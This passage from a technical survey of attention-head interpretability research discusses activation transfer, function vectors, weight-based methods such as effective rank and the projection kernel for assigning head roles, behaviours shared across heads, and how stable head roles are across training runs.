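| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
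| Mistral, comparisons | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (controls moved about as much) |

Restoring these heads repaired nearly all the damage, but none of them transferred the operation to another prompt. Quirke also tested two sets of five heads in Mistral and got the same result. Repair in the same prompt is therefore weak evidence that a head carries an operation, perhaps because restoring a head's output also restores everything else the head supplied.

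### Why function vectors transferred and these heads did not

A failed transfer could also mean that the test can't detect an operation that is present. Quirke checked this with positive controls, which are cases where transfer should work. In Qwen, a function vector for a comparison task raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt didn't say which comparison to make. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but it didn't override an existing one in this control, and the tests on individual heads required it to do that.

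He also trained a tiny model three times to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. In one of the three runs, the model stored the operation in a compact state, and changing that state made the model switch operations in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs formed no such strong state, so they couldn't test the method. The successful run shows that overriding an instruction is possible in principle, but he changed the residual stream of a toy model, which is quite different from changing one head's output in a large model.

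Todd and colleagues have some evidence of overriding in a real model. When the prompt said a word "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J completed it with an antonym only 2.4% of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 52.7%. The wording may be a weaker instruction than Quirke's explicit cue, but the result shows that an instruction in the text doesn't always determine the output.

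The two procedures differ in ways that could explain their results. A function vector averages over many prompts, which cancels out most details of any one prompt and leaves what the prompts share. Quirke moved activations from individual prompts, which kept details such as the times mentioned. Todd and colleagues also combined ten or more heads selected for restoring a task, while Quirke tested single heads and sets of five, selected by how much damage removing them caused. Averaging the clock-time head's output over many addition prompts before moving it would help separate these explanations.

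Quirke notes that he ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task, with 25 items per task and fixed wording, and that the earlier head-transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. He adds that the operation could also be stored in multi-layer perceptrons, in the residual stream or across larger groups of heads. He tested the residual stream in Qwen with problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. A probe could easily decode the inner operation there, but adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. This rules out a success rate above about 11% for this method. He concludes that the four kinds of evidence do not always agree, and leaves open whether a transferable state exists elsewhere.

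Activation transfer could also test the head in layer 32 of Qwen3-4B that keeps numbers and operators. A researcher would write two versions of a problem that differ only in one number, such as 40 minutes and 55 minutes, and replace the values that this head stores for "40" with those it stores for "55". If the head supplies the number to later steps, the model's answer should move toward the correct answer for 55 minutes. As a control, the researcher would insert values for "40" from an unrelated problem, which should change the answer much less. If both replacements changed the answer by similar amounts, the head would be carrying wider context, like Qwen's clock-time head. If neither changed it, other heads might be acting as backups.

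## Reading roles from the weights, and roles shared between heads

Attention maps, retention scores, ablation and activation transfer all depend on the text that researchers run through the model. The model's weights are the same for every text, so some researchers try to infer a head's role from its weights alone.

### What a head's matrices reveal without text

A head compares the vector $x_t$ at the current token with the vector $x_i$ at an earlier one. Leaving out scaling and position, the logit is

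$$q_t \cdot k_i = x_i^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_t$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ affect attention only through their product $M = W_K^\top W_Q$, the query-key matrix. Likewise, the value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes for each token it attends to. If multiplying the vector for "France" by this matrix gives a vector that makes "Paris" more likely, the head can produce capitals from country names, but it only does so in practice if it attends to those names.

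*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) uses the weights of six models to estimate how strongly each head implements each of 20 chosen operations. The estimates correlated with what the heads output on real text and were causally linked to the models' predictions. For some operations, the method also found heads that earlier studies had missed, possibly because their prompts didn't activate those heads.

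### Sorting heads by their query-key matrices

Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, used query-key matrices to separate retrieval heads from streaming heads, which DuoAttention does with trained gates. A query-key matrix can be broken into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. Each pair has a singular value $\sigma_k$ that gives the strength of the match. Yang and colleagues convert these values into shares and compute the effective rank:

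$$\hat\sigma_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \hat\sigma_k \ln \hat\sigma_k\Big)$$

With four equal singular values, the effective rank is 4. With values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it is about 2, because the first value is much larger than the rest. Yang and colleagues propose that a retrieval head attends to a few specific kinds of content and so has a low effective rank, while a streaming head has a high one.

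When several query heads share a KV head, the method averages their effective ranks. It then sorts the KV heads in each layer by this average and labels the half with the lowest averages as retrieval heads, which keep their full cache. The rest keep only the first and most recent tokens, as in DuoAttention. The table gives average scores on LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks, for different ways of choosing which half of the heads keeps a full cache.

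| Heads with a full cache | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 39.10 | 48.65 | 37.94 |
| Lowest effective rank | 38.78 | 47.55 | 34.95 |
| Chosen by DuoAttention's gates | 36.68 | 45.81 | 27.54 |
| Random | 29.53 | 30.89 | 25.57 |
| Highest effective rank | 21.45 | 23.31 | 23.52 |

The weights contain information about which heads depend on distant text. In a passkey test on Llama-3.1-8B with 32,000 tokens, restricting the heads with the lowest effective rank quickly destroyed accuracy, while restricting those with the highest had little effect.

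The comparison with learned labels is less informative. It compares benchmark scores without counting how many heads the two methods label the same way, and very different selections of heads could produce similar average scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, heads chosen by DuoAttention's gates also scored only two points higher than random heads, so the gates are a weak standard for that model.

The labels are also relative, because Yang and colleagues set the share of retrieval heads by hand and use the same share in every layer. Even a layer that needs no distant text therefore has some heads labelled as retrieval heads. *HydraHead* found that equal shares per layer lowered retrieval accuracy in its own models.

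It is also unclear why effective rank works. Stable rank is another measure of how concentrated the singular values are, but it gives more weight to the largest one:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Choosing heads by stable rank scored 32.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, barely better than choosing at random. A head with one singular value of 10 and 127 of 1 has a stable rank of about 2.3 but an effective rank of about 116 out of a possible 128, so Yang and colleagues' method would probably classify it as a streaming head despite its dominant direction. Effective rank evidently depends heavily on the many weak directions, which the proposed explanation barely covers.

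A more basic limitation is that the query-key matrix contains no information about what a head writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes the same point about scores based on attention.

Effective rank could still be a useful check on retention scores, because it gives one number per KV head without training text. If the windows in TRIM-KV's plots come from the model, heads with plain windows should tend to have a higher effective rank than other heads in their layer.

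### Measuring which heads can communicate

An induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so part of a head's role is its connection to other heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) estimates such connections from the weights. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head can write to only a 64-dimensional subspace of it. A head's queries, keys and values each read from a 64-dimensional subspace too. If the subspace an earlier head writes to overlaps with one a later head reads from, information can pass between them.

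The projection kernel measures this overlap using the principal angles $\theta_i$ between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on:

$$\mathrm{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Identical subspaces score 64, and subspaces that share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10. Yamagiwa and colleagues estimate that random subspaces in GPT-2 Small would score about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even a modest overlap is distinguishable from chance.

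Yamagiwa and colleagues checked the measure against heads that earlier researchers had labelled in a name-completion task like the one with Anna and Ben. The labels covered 36 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and included classes such as induction heads and heads that copy the name. They ranked pairs of heads by overlap and tested whether labelled heads came near the top. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one.

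| Measure | Output to queries | Output to keys | Output to values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition score of Elhage and colleagues | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Linear CKA, a general similarity measure | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |

The projection kernel did best for queries and keys, but for values it was only slightly better than chance. It also found strong links from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, as the standard account of induction predicts. Some links that researchers had established by intervention had low scores, so a low score can't rule out a connection.

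The measure was much worse at sorting heads into classes. When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the same kind of matrix across heads, a same-class pair ranked above another pair about 81% of the time. But few of the 10,296 possible pairs were same-class, and the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.047. Most of the highest-ranked pairs therefore came from different classes or included unlabelled heads.

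The method may be most useful for suggesting which heads to study. Head 7 in layer 4 had strong links to many earlier and later heads, and Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed from these links that it passes on information from the current position. To confirm this, they had to run text through the model, and the head's attention maps showed that it mostly attends to the current token. The method also suits older models better, because heads that share keys and values get tied scores on some measures. All three models they tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

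### One behavior in several heads

All these methods assume that each head has its own role. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested a different way of dividing up the weights. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads, then split each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

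Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes in one direction, $u_c$. A layer's query matrix produces the queries for all six heads, so $u_c$ has a part for each head, and a single subcomponent can change the queries of all six.

There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. To find a useful one, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how important each subcomponent is at each token. Training favors splits in which few subcomponents are important at once. It also requires the model's predictions to stay much the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is removed, even one chosen to disrupt the predictions as much as possible. This helps avoid the mistake in Wang's experiments, where removing writers and cancellers together made both look useless. If two subcomponents cancel out, removing just one changes the predictions, so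 both must count as important. The final split had about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 important at each token.

With this split, each head's logit becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

$$z^h_{t,i} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_{t-i}\, \tilde u_{c'}^h\big)\,(\tilde v_{c'} \cdot x_i)$$

Here $u_c^h$ is the part of a query subcomponent that belongs to head $h$, the tildes mark key subcomponents, and $R_{t-i}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. So a pair of subcomponents can favor nearby tokens in several heads at once.

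Bushnaq and colleagues found such a pair in the second layer. One head in that layer looked like a typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads also attended to recent tokens. The pair consisted of query subcomponent 316, which was important at 96.7% of tokens, and a key subcomponent that was important at 99.8%. Their combined effect was strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made no visible difference to average attention at short distances.

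The heads shared a way of choosing tokens but probably took different information from them. Their value-output matrices mostly read from subspaces no more similar than chance would predict. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak. If the heads do take different information, that would explain why a model might use several of them to attend to the same place, since each head can copy only a limited amount.

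The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, newlines and some common words. Together they direct attention to the boundaries of sentences and phrases. Two heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and another attends to boundaries much further back. The query subcomponent therefore contributes to at least two behaviors, and each behavior involves several heads.

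Some behaviors are concentrated in fewer heads. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there". Most of its weight is in one head, with some in a second and very little in the other four. How well a single head works as a unit of analysis can therefore depend on the behavior, even within one layer.

### What this means for scores per head

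Suppose five heads share a subcomponent that adds 3 to the previous token's attention logit in one head and 1 in each of the other four. This multiplies the odds of attending to that token by about 20 in the first head and about 2.7 in the others. A researcher who labels heads by a cut-off could label the first a previous-token head and give the other four no role. Removing the first head would leave part of the behavior in place, and the other four might seem to be backups even though all five had used the same mechanism all along.

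Retention scores have the same limitation. TRIM-KV's plots show local windows in several heads of Qwen3-4B, and one shared key subcomponent could keep full stops in several caches. If so, the same mechanism would appear several times in the scores. The gates could also create such similarities, since one small network produces the scores for all the KV heads in a layer. To separate these causes, a researcher could remove a shared query subcomponent, retrain the gates and check whether the windows weaken in several heads. Retraining is necessary because each gate receives the layer's input but not the queries.

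The findings of Bushnaq and colleagues are hard to extend to Qwen3-4B. Their model is tiny and doesn't share keys and values between heads. The split also loses some of the model's ability. When they kept only subcomponents with an importance above zero, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The split also held up only against short searches for harmful combinations. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25.3 after 160. Removing subcomponent 316 provides stronger evidence than the split as a whole because it directly tests a predicted effect.

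### Whether roles recur when a model is trained again

Saying that a role recurs across models can mean that every model of a given kind contains a head with that role, such as a previous-token head, or that the head at a particular layer and index always has it. The second claim is much stronger, because heads in a layer have no natural order, so head 3 in one training run need not correspond to head 3 in another.

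Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates several ways in which heads in different models can match, including their function, when they appear in training and where they are in the network. He measured attention to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each size from different random seeds. In every size, heads with strong previous-token attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score across all the models. The larger models developed such heads somewhat earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions varied much more, both between seeds and between sizes.

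The timing also holds for other abilities. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several abilities through 154 checkpoints from Pythia's training and found that each tended to develop after the same number of tokens in models of different sizes.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether each head has a counterpart in other training runs. They studied 26 model designs with 2 to 12 layers, training 50 copies of most designs and 5 of the largest, which matched GPT-2 Small. For each head $h$ in run $m$, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the results:

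$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \overline{\cos}\big(A_h^{(m)},\, A_{h'}^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, and $\overline{\cos}$ is the cosine similarity between two heads' attention maps, averaged over 100 prompts. A score of 1 means every other run has a head with the same attention pattern.

In a model with eight layers, the average was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so it could be even lower on the long texts for which people use cache eviction. Attention sinks may also inflate the scores, because two heads that mostly attend to the first token look alike even if they respond to different words elsewhere.

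In later layers, removing unstable heads tended to harm predictions more than removing stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. Switching to AdamW, a training method that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads, so models can build similar representations while dividing the work differently among their heads.

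He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found such differences with interventions. To find the smallest set of heads that carries the answer to a task, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer. A set was sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten training runs of Pythia-160M had similar accuracy, but some needed one head, some two and others at least three. In one pair of runs that differed only in their random seed, one run needed a single head and had 99% accuracy, while the other needed five and had 97%.

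Small samples can add false differences to these real ones. He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts supported a false claim about 38% of the time when the true value was close to the threshold. A description based on a single math problem, like that of Qwen3-4B's heads, is at least as prone to this error.

### How common recognizable roles are

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that about 17% to 19% of heads have identifiable specialized roles, and that this share stays constant as models grow. It classified 27 of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M and 65 of the 384 in Pythia-410M as specialized.

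This agreement comes partly from the method. The study examined only the top 30 heads in the smaller model and the top 80 in the larger one, so the share could not exceed 20.8% in either. A separate cut-off, where the ranking's scores level off, gave 16.0% and 18.2%. That is better evidence of a stable share, but it covers only a narrow range of model sizes and doesn't show that the remaining heads have no role.

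### How roles change during training

Layers may start out much more alike than they end up. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights of a simplified attention-only model early in training. At that stage, every layer learns approximately the same matrices, which reflect which words follow each other, which are interchangeable and which appear in similar contexts. The final output matrix grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the value matrices in proportion to the square of that number, and the query-key matrices in proportion to its fourth power. The model therefore begins to learn which word comes next before it learns much about where to attend. Differences between layers develop later, so the formulas can't explain why a particular layer of a finished model keeps full stops.

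The stable retrieval scores in Wu and colleagues' tests suggest that further training changes a model's heads less than retraining from scratch would. The label "layer 27, head 2 keeps full stops" might therefore also fit a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. If the developers retrained the model from a new seed, the same role could appear in another head, spread over several, or not appear.
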